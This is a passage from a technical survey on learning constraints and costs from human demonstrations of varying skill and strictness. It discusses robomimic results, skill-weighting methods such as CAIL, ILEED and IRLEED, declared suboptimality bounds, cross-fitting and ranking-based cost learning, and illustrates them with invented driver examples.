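The multi-human part of robomimic, a collection of robot manipulation data, is unusual in including such labels. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues describe it in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). Six people controlled simulated robot arms with smartphones while watching a video stream in a browser. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). Each person gave 50 demonstrations per task, for a total of 300 per task. For comparison, a single experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations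 of the same tasks.

In one task, Square, the arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The table gives the average length of the demonstrations and the success rates of policies that imitate them. Plain cloning predicts the action from the current observation alone, while cloning with memory uses a recurrent network to include earlier observations as well.

| Source of the demonstrations | Number | Average steps | Success, plain cloning | Success, cloning with memory |
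|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 100 | 185 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Okay | 100 | 265 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Worse | 100 | 357 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better and worse | 200 | 271 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six operators | 300 | 269 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Single experienced operator | 200 | 151 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding 100 demonstrations by the worse operators to 100 by the better ones lowered the success of plain cloning by 12 percentage points and raised that of cloning with memory by about 7. Whether weak demonstrations do harm therefore depends on the learner as well as the data. Even so, 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator gave better results than 300 from the mixed group with both methods. (The rates are averages over three training runs, each scored at its most successful checkpoint, so they are somewhat flattering.)

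These results measure task success, and Mandlekar and colleagues leave measures such as safety to future work. They treat a demonstration's length as a proxy for its quality, which is reasonable when everyone is trying to do the same thing with no special restrictions. Length would be a poor proxy in a dataset with mixed rules, because an operator who keeps well away from a fragile object also takes longer. The reward in robomimic can't distinguish careful operators from clumsy ones either, because it only registers whether the robot completed the task. A clumsy success and an elegant one score the same unless discounting or a time penalty separates them.

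The labels also have limits. The operators were between tens and several thousands of miles from the simulation server, so differences in their connections could explain part of the gap in their performance. In Transport, a two-armed task, the demonstrators worked in pairs. Two better operators averaged 461 steps, two worse operators averaged 778, and a mixed pair averaged 734. Someone who saw only the mixed pair's record might badly underrate the better operator.

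A demonstrator's identity doesn't guarantee the quality of their demonstrations either. For another test, one experienced operator recorded 100 good attempts to put a can in a bin and 100 in which they deliberately tossed it away. Cloning with memory succeeded 70% of the time when trained on this data, although it succeeds almost every time with 100 good demonstrations alone. Labeling each attempt as a success or failure would have separated the good ones from the bad, which the operator's name could not do.

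### Comparing return with cost

A demonstrator's skill can be separated from their strictness if the reward is known and there is a candidate for the cost. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) define a demonstrator's suboptimality as the best return any policy could earn minus the return the demonstrator earned. This suits their problem of recovering a reward from several imperfect people. When people obey different constraints, though, the definition also counts the return they give up by obeying as a lack of skill.

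A fairer comparison is with the best return attainable at the demonstrator's own cost. Let F(κ) be the highest expected return of any policy whose expected cost is at most κ. For demonstrator k, with expected return R_k and expected cost C_k,

shortfall in skill = F(C_k) − R_k

Strictness is the position C_k along the curve. Suppose that the best return is 100 at cost 5 and 72 at cost 0, and that a higher cost earns nothing more. Three invented drivers, P, Q and R, then compare as follows:

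| Driver | Return | Cost | Best return at that cost | Shortfall in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Q | 70 | 5 | 100 | 30 |
| R | 70 | 0 | 72 | 2 |

Q and R earn the same, and both have a suboptimality of 30 by Kim and colleagues' measure. But Q is an unskilled driver with the same limit as P, while R is a skilled driver with a stricter one. Of the 30 points that R gives up, 28 come from the stricter limit and only 2 from poor driving.

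The difference matters for methods in which the user states how good each demonstrator is. Kim and colleagues require an upper bound on each person's suboptimality and keep only the rewards consistent with all the bounds. They prove that this can work without any near-optimal demonstrator if there is enough coverage and the bounds don't rule out the true reward. A supervisor who knows that R drives well might state a bound of 5, but R's true suboptimality is 30, so the method would discard the true reward.

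One way to estimate F is to train a constrained policy in a simulator at each of several budgets. Another is to use only the recorded trajectories. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the frontier of a dataset as the highest return of any trajectory whose cost is at or below a threshold. They assume clean data that a policy could reliably reproduce, and warn that noise or a lucky start can produce trajectories with an improbably high return at low cost. If one driver at cost 0 meets only green lights and scores 90, the recorded frontier at cost 0 rises from 72 to 90, and R's shortfall grows from 2 to 20 although R drives no worse.

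The recorded frontier can also be too low. If P's trips were missing from the data, Q might look like the best possible driver at cost 5. It is safer to compare each driver's averages over similar starting conditions, with enough trips for the averages to be meaningful. If a driver's returns have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 50 trips has a standard error of 2.8, which is more than R's shortfall.

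The same plot can show whether low cost is evidence of a rule. Liu, Guo and colleagues subtract the best return at or above a cost threshold from the best return at or below it. With a threshold of 0, the example gives 72 − 100 = −28, so R kept cost low even though a higher cost could have earned 28 more. A positive difference would mean that higher costs earned nobody more, so low cost could result from pursuing the reward alone.

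The cost function is what constraint inference is supposed to find, so the analyst doesn't have it at the start and has to try several measured quantities instead, such as seconds at close range, speed and time in the bus lane. A driver who falls short of the frontier on one plot may be near it on another. Someone who falls short on all of them is either unskilled or obeying a rule about something that nobody measured.

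### When low skill looks like a rule

Running constraint inference on Q's trips is unlikely to reveal that Q is unskilled. Gaurav and colleagues hypothesise that, if demonstrations are suboptimal, their method would learn alternative constraints under which those demonstrations are optimal. For example, if Q loses time by never overtaking, the method might infer a ban on overtaking.

If the cost function can take any form, there is always a constraint under which a demonstrator is optimal. One such constraint sets the cost equal to the reward and the budget equal to the demonstrator's own return. For Q, this means earning no more than 70. No policy that satisfies this constraint can do better than Q, so Q is optimal under it. The constraint is not a plausible traffic rule, but it shows that being optimal under some constraint is no evidence of skill.

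A good match between the fitted policy and the demonstrations doesn't show that an inferred constraint is real either, because the imaginary ban on overtaking reproduces Q's trips as well as a real ban would.

Inconsistency can help under a hard constraint. If Q overtakes on some trips and dawdles behind a tractor on others, the fitted constraint can't forbid overtaking altogether, so part of the missing return remains unexplained. A soft constraint can absorb this behaviour by allowing some overtaking. Separately, Gaurav and colleagues tested the effect of random variation on grids where moves sometimes went astray. They found that a little noise in the demonstrations improved the inferred constraint, while too much made it worse.

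### Operators limited by their equipment

A skilled person with no rule to follow can still perform poorly because of the controls. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) study this case in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*. One of their examples is a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. The operator has to keep switching axes, so the recorded motion is slow and broken into segments, even though the arm could move along all its axes at once.

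In a simple grid test, the demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, and reached the goal by following the top row and then the right-hand column. The learner could also move diagonally. If a constraint-inference method assumes the demonstrator had the same moves, the unused diagonal looks like a shortcut the demonstrator avoided because of a constraint. The method might therefore forbid diagonal moves, or the middle of the grid, when only the demonstrator's controls kept it off the diagonal.

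Li and colleagues avoid copying the limitation by learning a reward that depends on how close a state is to the goal rather than on the demonstrator's actions. They estimate closeness from the time remaining in each demonstration. When the robot's own attempts pass through unfamiliar states, the method interpolates between states where its estimates are reliable. In the grid test, this was the only method they tried that found the diagonal. On a real arm picking up an object, their policy took 12 seconds per trial, compared with 100 for a policy trained by plain cloning.

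This method assumes that the demonstrators avoided the shortcut because they couldn't take it, so using it would be dangerous if they were avoiding a hazard instead. A hazard in the middle of the grid could have led to the same demonstrations, and the learned policy would have gone straight through it. A faster policy therefore doesn't show that the discarded limit was only a limit of the equipment.

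When the interface is known, a simpler remedy for constraint inference is to give the nominal policy the same controls as the demonstrator. Its best route then also follows the edge of the grid, so no constraint is needed to explain why the demonstrator didn't take a shortcut. The return–cost comparison needs the same correction, since a joystick operator may be far below the robot's frontier but on the frontier achievable with a joystick.

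Sometimes the interface limit is a safety measure. Li and colleagues restricted the demonstrator's actions in several simulated tasks to imitate recording sessions where a fast robot's controls are restricted for safety and reliability. Whether the limit should still apply after training depends on its purpose. If it protected an inexperienced operator, it may no longer be needed, but if it protected people near the robot, it probably still is.

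### Fitting a constraint to one person and testing it on the others

Cross-fitting uses differences between people more directly, by inferring a constraint from one demonstrator and counting how often the others break it.

1. Split each person's trips at random into a fitting half and a test half.
2. Run the same constraint-inference method on each person's fitting half, with the reward for that person's task and the same settings throughout.
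3. For each fitted constraint, calculate the violation rate on everyone's test trips, including those of the person it came from.
4. Repeat with different random splits to see how much the rates vary.

For a soft constraint, step 3 compares each person's average cost with the fitted budget. The baseline is a person's violation rate on their own test trips. It reflects prohibitions that arise only because half the trips happened to miss a place, and it can be high when there are few demonstrations.

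For P, Q and R, the results might look like this (again with invented numbers):

| Constraint fitted to | Broken on P's trips | Broken on Q's trips | Broken on R's trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Q | 90% | 8% | 35% |
| R | 95% | 93% | 5% |

R keeps to P's constraint about as well as P does, but P breaks R's constraint on almost every trip. This suggests that R follows a stricter version of the same rule. If each often broke the other's constraint, their rules might cover different things, like those of the two robot types with opposite forbidden regions. If each rarely broke the other's constraint, that would be a reason to treat them as one demonstrator type. With many people, the table is also a starting point for grouping them automatically.

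The simplest explanation for Q is that Q has the same rule as P but drives badly. Q's return is 30 points lower than P's at the same cost, and Q also keeps to P's constraint. Q is more difficult to diagnose because the constraint fitted to Q includes the imaginary ban on overtaking. P therefore breaks that constraint on 90% of trips, which makes Q look like someone with a special rule.

Differences in goals can also produce false results. If the method wrongly infers from a sightseer's detour that the fast road is banned, every commuter appears to break that rule. Using the right reward for each person removes this error. Different starting points can have a similar effect, because a driver who never starts near the bus lane provides little evidence about it.

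### What the checks need and what they leave open

| Check | What it needs | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the records | Labels for person, task, equipment and conditions | People with the same labels but different private rules |
| Return–cost comparison from recorded trips | Known reward, a candidate cost, names for averaging by person | Skill with luck, or with a rule about an unmeasured quantity |
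| Return–cost comparison with a simulator | All of the above, plus a simulator with the demonstrator's own controls | Low skill with a rule about an unmeasured quantity |
| Cross-fitting | Names, known rewards, enough trips per person, usually a simulator | Rules with persistent mistakes, unknown goals or equipment limits |

Cross-fitting also takes a lot of computation, because every constraint needs its own run of the fitting loop. Beliaev and colleagues mention a robot dataset with 54 contributors, which would need 54 fitted constraints for each random split. An analyst could start with the few people who contributed most, or with those furthest apart on the return–cost plot.

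If trips aren't labelled by driver, each trip can still be plotted by return and cost, but a low point could come from a good driver on a bad day. Learned skill estimates don't remove the ambiguity either because, as Beliaev and colleagues note, one policy can look like a low-skill version of another.

If Q never overtakes, Q may be bad at it or Q's employer may forbid it. Both explanations predict the same trips, return and number of seconds at close range, so even perfect records of every trip can't distinguish them, and more trips on the same roads won't help. Asking Q or the employer might, and so might giving Q a few lessons, since lessons should improve a weak skill but should not make Q ignore a company rule.

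## Weighting demonstrations by the demonstrator's skill

If Q turns out to be a beginner, a natural response is to give Q's trips less weight. A confidence weight does this by multiplying a demonstration's contribution to training by a number meant to reflect its quality. It is unrelated to the confidence level that a user may set for how strict an inferred constraint should be. The methods for choosing these weights come from imitation learning, which aims to copy good behaviour, so they need some care when the aim is to find out what is forbidden.

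### Confidence scores for part of the data

It is often easier to judge a performance than to give one, and a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to produce it. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, built two methods on this observation. They assume that the pool mixes trajectories from an optimal policy with trajectories from worse ones. Some state-action pairs come with a confidence score r(s, a), which is the probability that the pair came from the optimal policy. If the optimal policy supplied a share α of the data, Bayes' rule gives its occupancy measure:

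ρ_opt(s, a) = r(s, a) ρ_pool(s, a) / α

Weighting each pair by r/α therefore turns the pool into data from the optimal policy alone. With α = 1/3, a pair with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7, and a pair with a score of 0.1 gets 0.3. The average weight across the pool is 1.

Their first method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier on the scored and unscored pairs together and uses it to predict the missing scores. It then runs adversarial imitation on the weighted data, training one network to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations while the learner tries to make the two indistinguishable. Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the imitation.

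The other method, IC-GAIL, does not predict scores. It mixes the learner's behaviour (share α) with the non-optimal part of the data (share 1 − α) and trains the learner until this mixture matches the whole pool. Because the non-optimal part is the same in the mixture and the pool, the learner has to match the optimal policy. When α is small, the learner's behaviour hardly affects the comparison and training is slow, so in practice Wu and colleagues raised the learner's share to at least 0.7.

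They tested both methods on simulated robots. One fully trained policy and two half-trained ones supplied equal amounts of data, so about a third was optimal, and a random 20% of the pairs had scores. Both methods beat unweighted imitation of the whole pool by a wide margin, and they also beat weighted imitation of the scored pairs alone. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but reached near-optimal policies in four tasks. More unscored data helped, and random noise in the scores did little harm in the one task where they tried it.

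However, a classifier produced the scores, and human errors are unlikely to be as random as the added noise. A labeller who mistakes caution for incompetence will do so every time. Sometimes no scores are available. For a later comparison, *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) re-implemented both methods and used each demonstrator's normalised reward as the confidence score. This is sensible if the reward includes everything that matters, but by definition it omits hidden constraints.

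### Weights learned from the resulting policy

Another approach is to choose the weights that produce the best learner. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) do this with CAIL, introduced in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*. The inner loss L_in measures how well a model with parameters θ imitates the weighted demonstrations, and the outer loss L_out measures how good the resulting model is. Their implementation computes the outer loss using a small number of trajectories that someone has ranked from best to worst.

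Each round has three updates, where w stands for the weights and μ and η are step sizes:

1. Take a trial step of imitation with the current weights: θ′ = θ − μ ∇_θ L_in(θ, w).
2. Change the weights in the direction that would have made the trial model better: w ← w − η ∇_w L_out(θ′).
3. Go back to the original θ and take the real step with the new weights: θ ← θ − μ ∇_θ L_in(θ, w).

The method raises a demonstration's weight if doing so would have improved the trial model. Zhang and colleagues prove that the outer loss never rises from one round to the next if the steps are small enough and the inner and outer losses move θ in similar directions. The method doesn't need any optimal demonstrations, and they report that it reached higher returns than other imitation methods in simulation and on a real robot.

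They define the ideal weights as those for which the reweighted data correspond to the policy with the highest expected return.

### Skill estimated from the demonstrators' names

Beliaev and colleagues' method, ILEED, needs neither scores nor rankings, only a record of who produced each trajectory. It treats every demonstrator as a noisy copy of one expert. When there is a finite set A of actions, demonstrator i in state s follows the expert's policy π* with probability eᵢ(s) and otherwise acts at random:

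πᵢ(a | s) = eᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − eᵢ(s)) / |A|

The expertise eᵢ(s) is between 0 and 1. It depends on how well the demonstrator's estimated abilities match those the state requires, so one person can be good at junctions and poor at parking. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, lower expertise means that the demonstrator's actions are spread more widely around the expert's action. The method fits the expert's policy and each demonstrator's expertise together by maximum likelihood.

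No explicit weight appears in this model, but differentiating the likelihood produces one. Each recorded action contributes to the update of π* in proportion to

eᵢ π*(a | s) / [eᵢ π*(a | s) + (1 − eᵢ) / |A|]

which is the model's probability that the action came from expertise and not from chance. Suppose that there are four actions and a demonstrator has an expertise of 0.5. An action that the current policy would take 90% of the time has a weight of 0.78, while one that it would take 5% of the time has a weight of 0.17.

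Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. In one setting, a small grid world with a large penalty for hitting obstacles, ILEED scored 0.91 and plain cloning 0.18 when one of ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost at random. When all ten were competent, ILEED scored 0.94 and plain cloning still only 0.63, so bad demonstrations cannot be the only cause of the gap.

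The results on robomimic's Square task are more informative because the demonstrators were people. The table compares ILEED to cloning with memory on the same groups of operators as before.

| Source of the demonstrations | Cloning with memory | ILEED | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
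| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
| All six operators | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0 |

If the benefit came from discounting weak operators, the gains should be largest where skill varies most. Instead, they are largest within a single skill group and disappear when all six operators are pooled. The larger pools also contain more data, which may leave less room for improvement, and each figure averages only three training runs. Still, the table is only weak evidence that estimating skill solves the problem of mixed skill.

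The skill estimates look better. When chess players were divided into five groups by rating, their estimated expertise in endgames rose with every group, though only from 0.921 to 0.933. Estimating skill separately for each state didn't help in the chess experiment, the grid worlds or Square. It did help in a simulated sequence of three tasks with three demonstrators, each an expert in one task and almost random in the other two. There the learned policy scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

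### The successor for rewards

ILEED copies actions and can only describe mistakes as noise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) addresses both limitations with a method called IRLEED. It assumes one true reward θ·f(s, a), a weighted sum of features f, and that demonstrator i pursues a distorted version, (θ + εᵢ)·f(s, a), with precision βᵢ. For example, εᵢ is large for a driver who wrongly believes that the coast road is fast, while βᵢ is low for a driver who has the right beliefs but keeps missing turnings.

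The gradient for the shared reward is

∇_θ L = Σᵢ βᵢ (f̂ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)

where f̂ᵢ is the average feature total in demonstrator i's trajectories and f̄ᵢ is the total that the current model of that demonstrator predicts. Precise demonstrators therefore have more influence. The method estimates βᵢ too, and lowers it when the model of a demonstrator earns more than the demonstrator did under the reward that the demonstrator supposedly pursues. Without a penalty on large εᵢ, it could explain everybody with a private reward and leave the shared one at zero.

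On simulated grids with five imperfect demonstrators, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. On two Atari games, with data from a trained policy and from human players, IRLEED beat ILEED by 41% and its own unweighted counterpart by 17%. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered reward only on the grids, and they offer no guarantee that it will be closer to the true reward than one recovered by an unweighted method.

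These experiments all evaluate policies, rewards or estimates of skill, not learned constraints. The grid world with obstacles comes closest, but its collision penalty is part of the score, and ILEED produces no separate, reusable collision rule. The percentages above therefore don't show how much weighting demonstrations by skill would improve a learned constraint.

### The weighted constraint gradient

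The same idea carries over to the permissibility function φ. Let wᵢ be the weight of demonstrator i, with the weights adding up to 1. The gradient from the first section becomes

∇L_w = Σᵢ wᵢ [(average of ∇ log φ over i's demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log φ over nominal trajectories with skill βᵢ)]

If every demonstrator has the same β, the nominal trajectories are the same for everyone, and the gradient reduces to the pooled gradient with wᵢ in place of each demonstrator's share of the data. These weights change only the mixture shares, so all the earlier results about mixture shares apply to them.

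Weighting demonstrations by skill can be useful when people break a rule by accident. Suppose that novices make 30% of the trips and clip the kerb on 10% of them, experts clip it on 1% of theirs, and a driver with no constraint would clip it on 20%. The pooled rate is 3.7%, which gives a permissibility of 0.15. Reducing the novices' share of the total weight from 30% to 10% lowers the rate to 1.9% and the permissibility to 0.08, which makes the rule against clipping the kerb clearer.

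Weighting doesn't help in the same way with hard constraints, because a single demonstration that violates a candidate constraint still rules that constraint out. The weight is an exponent on the trajectory's probability, which is zero under the violated constraint, and zero to any positive power is still zero. The constraint becomes possible again only if the weight is exactly zero, which is the same as deleting the demonstration.

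Skill can also enter through βᵢ. In IRLEED, βᵢ multiplies each demonstrator's contribution to the reward gradient because it multiplies the whole reward in the likelihood. The constraint likelihood is proportional to exp(βᵢ R(τ)) φ(τ), where βᵢ multiplies only the known reward. Its gradient with respect to φ therefore weights every demonstration equally, regardless of skill, and βᵢ affects only the nominal trajectories used for comparison. If the constraint is instead a penalty inside the reward, φ(τ) is raised to the power βᵢ, and βᵢ again weights each demonstrator's contribution.

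Choosing between these forms means making an assumption about novices. With φ(τ) alone, novices pursue the reward less well than experts but respect the limits just as strictly. With the exponent, they also break the limits more often. The first assumption seems right for a nervous learner driver who never speeds, and the second for one who often clips the kerb.

Getting βᵢ right can matter even when all the weights are equal. In the two-bridge example without the lion, the lower route earns 2 and the upper route earns 1. A demonstrator with β = 1 takes the lower bridge on 73% of trips, while a novice with β = 0.1 takes it on 52%. If a method assumes β = 1 for everyone, the novice's 52% is below the nominal 73%, which wrongly suggests that something discourages use of the lower bridge. The bridge's permissibility φ, fitted to the novice alone, falls to 0.41. With β = 0.1, the nominal rate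 is also 52%, so φ stays at 1 and the novice's trips don't need to be discounted.

The method still has to estimate βᵢ, and an estimate that is too low can make it miss a real constraint as easily as one that is too high can make it infer a false one. It is safest to estimate skill on stretches of road where nobody suspects a special rule.

### The rule-breaker with the highest return

When breaking a rule pays, weighting by return favours the people who break it. Suppose that two private-car drivers each supply half of a dataset and are subject to the same rules. The rule-keeper has an average return of 80. The rule-breaker gets 100 by speeding, following too closely and using the bus lane on 10% of trips. Weights proportional to exp(return / 20) give the rule-breaker

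e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴) = 148.4 / (148.4 + 54.6) ≈ 73%

of the influence from half the data.

The table shows how this affects the constraint under several weighting rules. As before, a driver with no constraint would use the bus lane on 10% of trips. The rule-breaker spends 30 seconds per trip closer than 40 metres to the car in front, and the rule-keeper spends none.

| Weights | Influence of the rule-breaker | Permissibility of the bus lane | Budget for close following |
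|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.47 | 15.0 seconds |
| Proportional to return | 56% | 0.53 | 16.7 seconds |
| Proportional to exp(return / 20) | 73% | 0.71 | 21.9 seconds |
| Proportional to exp(return / 5) | 98% | 0.98 | 29.5 seconds |
| Return rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 30.0 seconds |

The correct values are a permissibility of 0 and a budget of 0 seconds. Equal weights give the wrong values, and every other row is worse. With a cut-off of 0.5, even the mildest return-based weighting changes the bus lane from closed to open. Harsher weightings, which someone might choose to exclude bad drivers more reliably, nearly remove the only evidence for the constraint.

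CAIL could produce the same result. With weights of 73% on the rule-breaker's return of 100 and 27% on the other demonstrator's return of 80, the average is 94.6. The average is highest when the rule-breaker has all the weight, so that is the ideal weighting for this pair by Zhang and colleagues' definition. The ranked trajectories in the outer loss could prevent this if the people ranking them put rule-breaking trips at the bottom, but they would need to notice the violations.

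ILEED doesn't use returns, so a high return doesn't give the rule-breaker's demonstrations more weight. However, it tends to treat the majority as the experts. At a junction where 60% of drivers always enter the bus lane and 40% never do, the likelihood is highest when the expert's policy is to enter, the 60% have an expertise near 1 and the 40% have an expertise near 0. The model then treats the drivers who stay out as choosing at random, although they all made the same choice every time. If the shares were reversed, ILEED would learn to stay out.

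IRLEED can represent consistent differences between demonstrators, but it does so with εᵢ, the same term it uses for mistaken beliefs. It would therefore treat a lorry driver's lower speed limit as a dislike of speed and try to filter it out of the shared reward.

### Measuring skill at equal cost

One remedy is to score skill only among demonstrators with the same cost, using the return–cost comparison from the previous section. In that example, P and Q have the same cost, R has none, and their shortfalls in skill are 0, 30 and 2. With equal numbers of trips, the two kinds of weight compare as follows:

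| Driver | Return | Weight from exp(return / 20) | Weight from exp(−shortfall / 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, skilled, laxer limit | 100 | 69% | 47% |
| Q, unskilled, laxer limit | 70 | 15% | 10% |
| R, skilled, stricter limit | 70 | 15% | 43% |

Weighting by return gives the careful driver and the bad driver the same weight. Weighting by shortfall gives the careful driver nearly the same weight as P. However, it doesn't determine whose limit is right, and a single constraint fitted with these weights is still an average of two rules.

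An analyst could estimate the cost function for this comparison iteratively, by fitting a constraint with equal weights, using it to compute everyone's cost, then reweighting and fitting again. Errors in the first fit might carry over to later ones. In the example with the rule-breaker, equal weights give the bus lane a permissibility of 0.47, so the computed cost of a trip through it is only 0.53, which leaves out about half of the violation. Measured quantities such as seconds at close range are probably a safer starting point.

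Demonstrations could also be scored for rule-keeping instead of skill. Wu and colleagues remark that their confidence score can stand for any property, and suggest solubility for a program that generates chemicals. Here r would be the probability that a trip respects the rules. This suits unwritten limits because a passenger can often tell that the driver is too close without being able to state the right distance.

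The scores don't have to be perfect for a soft rule. Suppose that labellers give trips through the bus lane a score of 0.1 when it should be 0, and all other trips a score of 1. Weighting reduces the bus-lane trips from 5% of the two drivers' data to about 0.5%, and the permissibility of the lane falls from 0.47 to 0.05. But if labellers systematically fail to recognise a violation, the reweighted dataset will look clean while still containing it.

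### Declared bounds instead of weights

Even when there is no hidden constraint and the weights reflect skill correctly, enough bad demonstrators can outweigh a good one in a weighted sum. Instead of summing, Kim and colleagues' method, introduced in the previous section, keeps only the rewards allowed by every declared bound on a demonstrator's suboptimality.

Each bound is a linear condition on the reward, so in small problems a standard linear program can search the set of rewards that satisfy every bound. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set. It always contains useless rewards, such as one that assigns everything the same value, so the method selects the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a deliberately poor baseline policy.

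A two-option example from Kim and colleagues, with numbers chosen here to fit their construction, shows how using declared bounds differs from weighting. Option A is better than option B. One good demonstrator chooses A 99% of the time and has a declared bound of 0.01. The other 22 demonstrators always choose B, and their declared bound of 1 rules out nothing. A maximum-entropy method gives the good demonstrator a precision of β = 5 and the others β = 0.5. Even with this tenfold difference, the most likely reward values B above A by at least 0.5, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1.

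The 22 don't affect the intersection because their bounds carry no information. The good demonstrator's bound allows B to exceed A by at most about 0.01. Kim and colleagues prove that for any fixed, positive values of β, there is a dataset with enough bad demonstrators to produce such an error, however good the good demonstrator is. The proof doesn't cover methods that estimate β from the data, as IRLEED does, but the bus-lane example suggests that these can also follow a majority.

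Ranking methods, which learn from comparisons between demonstrations, can also keep a constant error. In one example, a perfect demonstrator and two identical mediocre ones are each ranked above a bad one. All three comparisons are correct, but two of them come from the mediocre demonstrators, so the fitted reward goes entirely to the action those two prefer.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. Each demonstrator knew how to use some portals and ignored the rest. The score measures how suboptimal the truly best policy is under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so 0 is ideal.

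| Demonstrators | Number | Declared bounds | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the last row, none of the 20 people was good overall, but together they knew every portal. The intersection used this knowledge, while maximum entropy hardly improved. However, the experiment doesn't test skill weighting, because the maximum-entropy method used β = 1 for everyone.

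The language-model experiment had the same structure, with five artificial demonstrators who each knew how to call one of five arithmetic tools and made incorrect calls to the others. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score answers, and measured how often it scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one. The average was 70.2% with declared bounds and 32.3% with maximum entropy. A model that scored all answers equally would get 50%. With declared bounds, the rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five.

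These results concern rewards and depend on correct bounds. A bound that is too tight can rule out the true reward, as happened with the supervisor who declared a bound of 5 for R. If a bound is too loose, the only harm is that the demonstrator's data becomes uninformative.

The construction could also be used to infer an unknown constraint when the reward is known. Under each candidate constraint, every demonstrator's return would have to be within a declared distance of the best return the constraint allows, and any excess over the budget would have to be within a declared limit. The rule-keeper's return is 80, and suppose the best return without close following is 82. With no rule, the best return would be at least 100, and the rule-keeper would fall short by at least 20. A declared bound of 5 excludes this, so the kind of bound that misled the reward method is evidence for a constraint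 here. But the 40-metre rule remains a candidate only if the declared limits also let the rule-breaker exceed the budget by 30 seconds. If they allow no one any excess, the intersection excludes the true rule.

When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while checking performance. When learning a constraint, the choice of bound could determine which rule is inferred, if any. A bound of 25 on the rule-keeper would leave "no rule" as a possible explanation, while a bound of 15 would exclude it. Measuring performance by return wouldn't help choose between these bounds, because a policy with no rule to follow usually gets a higher return.

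## Learning costs from ranked trajectories

A supervisor who can't quantify how suboptimal a driver is may still be able to judge which of two trips was safer. Ranking methods learn from such comparisons, so they can use a novice's trips as examples of what to avoid, whereas weighting methods reduce the influence of those trips. None of the demonstrators has to be good, as long as some trips are safer than others.

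### From an ordering to a cost

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one trip to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For safety, the score of a trip τ is its total cost C(τ), the sum of c(s, a) over its steps. The probability that someone judges trip 1 safer than trip 2 is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(C(τ₁) − C(τ₂)))

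If the costs are equal, P is 50%. If trip 1 costs 2 and trip 2 costs 5, P is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%, so under this model about one comparison in twenty gets a wrong answer.

Learning means adjusting c to make the recorded judgements more probable. When someone has judged trip 1 safer, the derivative of log P with respect to c(s, a) is

(1 − P) × (visits to (s, a) in trip 2 − visits in trip 1)

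The cost therefore rises wherever the worse trip spent more time and falls wherever the better one did. If the two trips differ only in 30 seconds of close following, the whole update comes from those seconds. The gradient for the permissibility function also depended on a difference in visits, but it compared demonstrations with a nominal policy. Here both trips come from the dataset, so learning the cost doesn't require training a policy. The factor 1 − P scales the update, dropping from 0.5 when the costs are equal to 0.05 when the gap reaches 3.

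Real trips differ in many ways at once, and a single comparison changes the learned cost of every feature that differs. If the worse trip happened to pass a school, the learned cost of driving past schools rises slightly. This error averages out only if other comparisons include safe trips past the school.

### What changes when the target is a cost

Methods that learn from ranked demonstrations come from reward learning. In *SafeMIL* (2025), Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran describe T-REX, a 2019 method that learns a reward that gives higher-ranked trajectories higher totals, then trains a policy on it. Rankings can be hard to obtain, so two methods from 2020, D-REX and SSRR, generate their own. They learn a policy from imperfect demonstrations and add noise to it to produce trajectories of varying quality.

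Reversing the sign of a learned reward doesn't give a reliable safety cost. One reason is that an overall ranking mixes return with cost. In the earlier example, driver P earned 100 at a cost of 5, Q earned 70 at a cost of 5, and R earned 70 at no cost. Someone who would give up 1 point of return to avoid a unit of cost scores them 95, 65 and 70, so P comes first. Someone who would give up 10 points scores them 50, 20 and 70, so R comes first. A method that treated the first person's ranking as a safety ranking would conclude that P drives more safely than R. From either person's ranking, it would conclude that P is safer than Q, although their costs are equal. The ranker can avoid this by judging safety alone, or the method can subtract a known reward before fitting a cost to the ranking.

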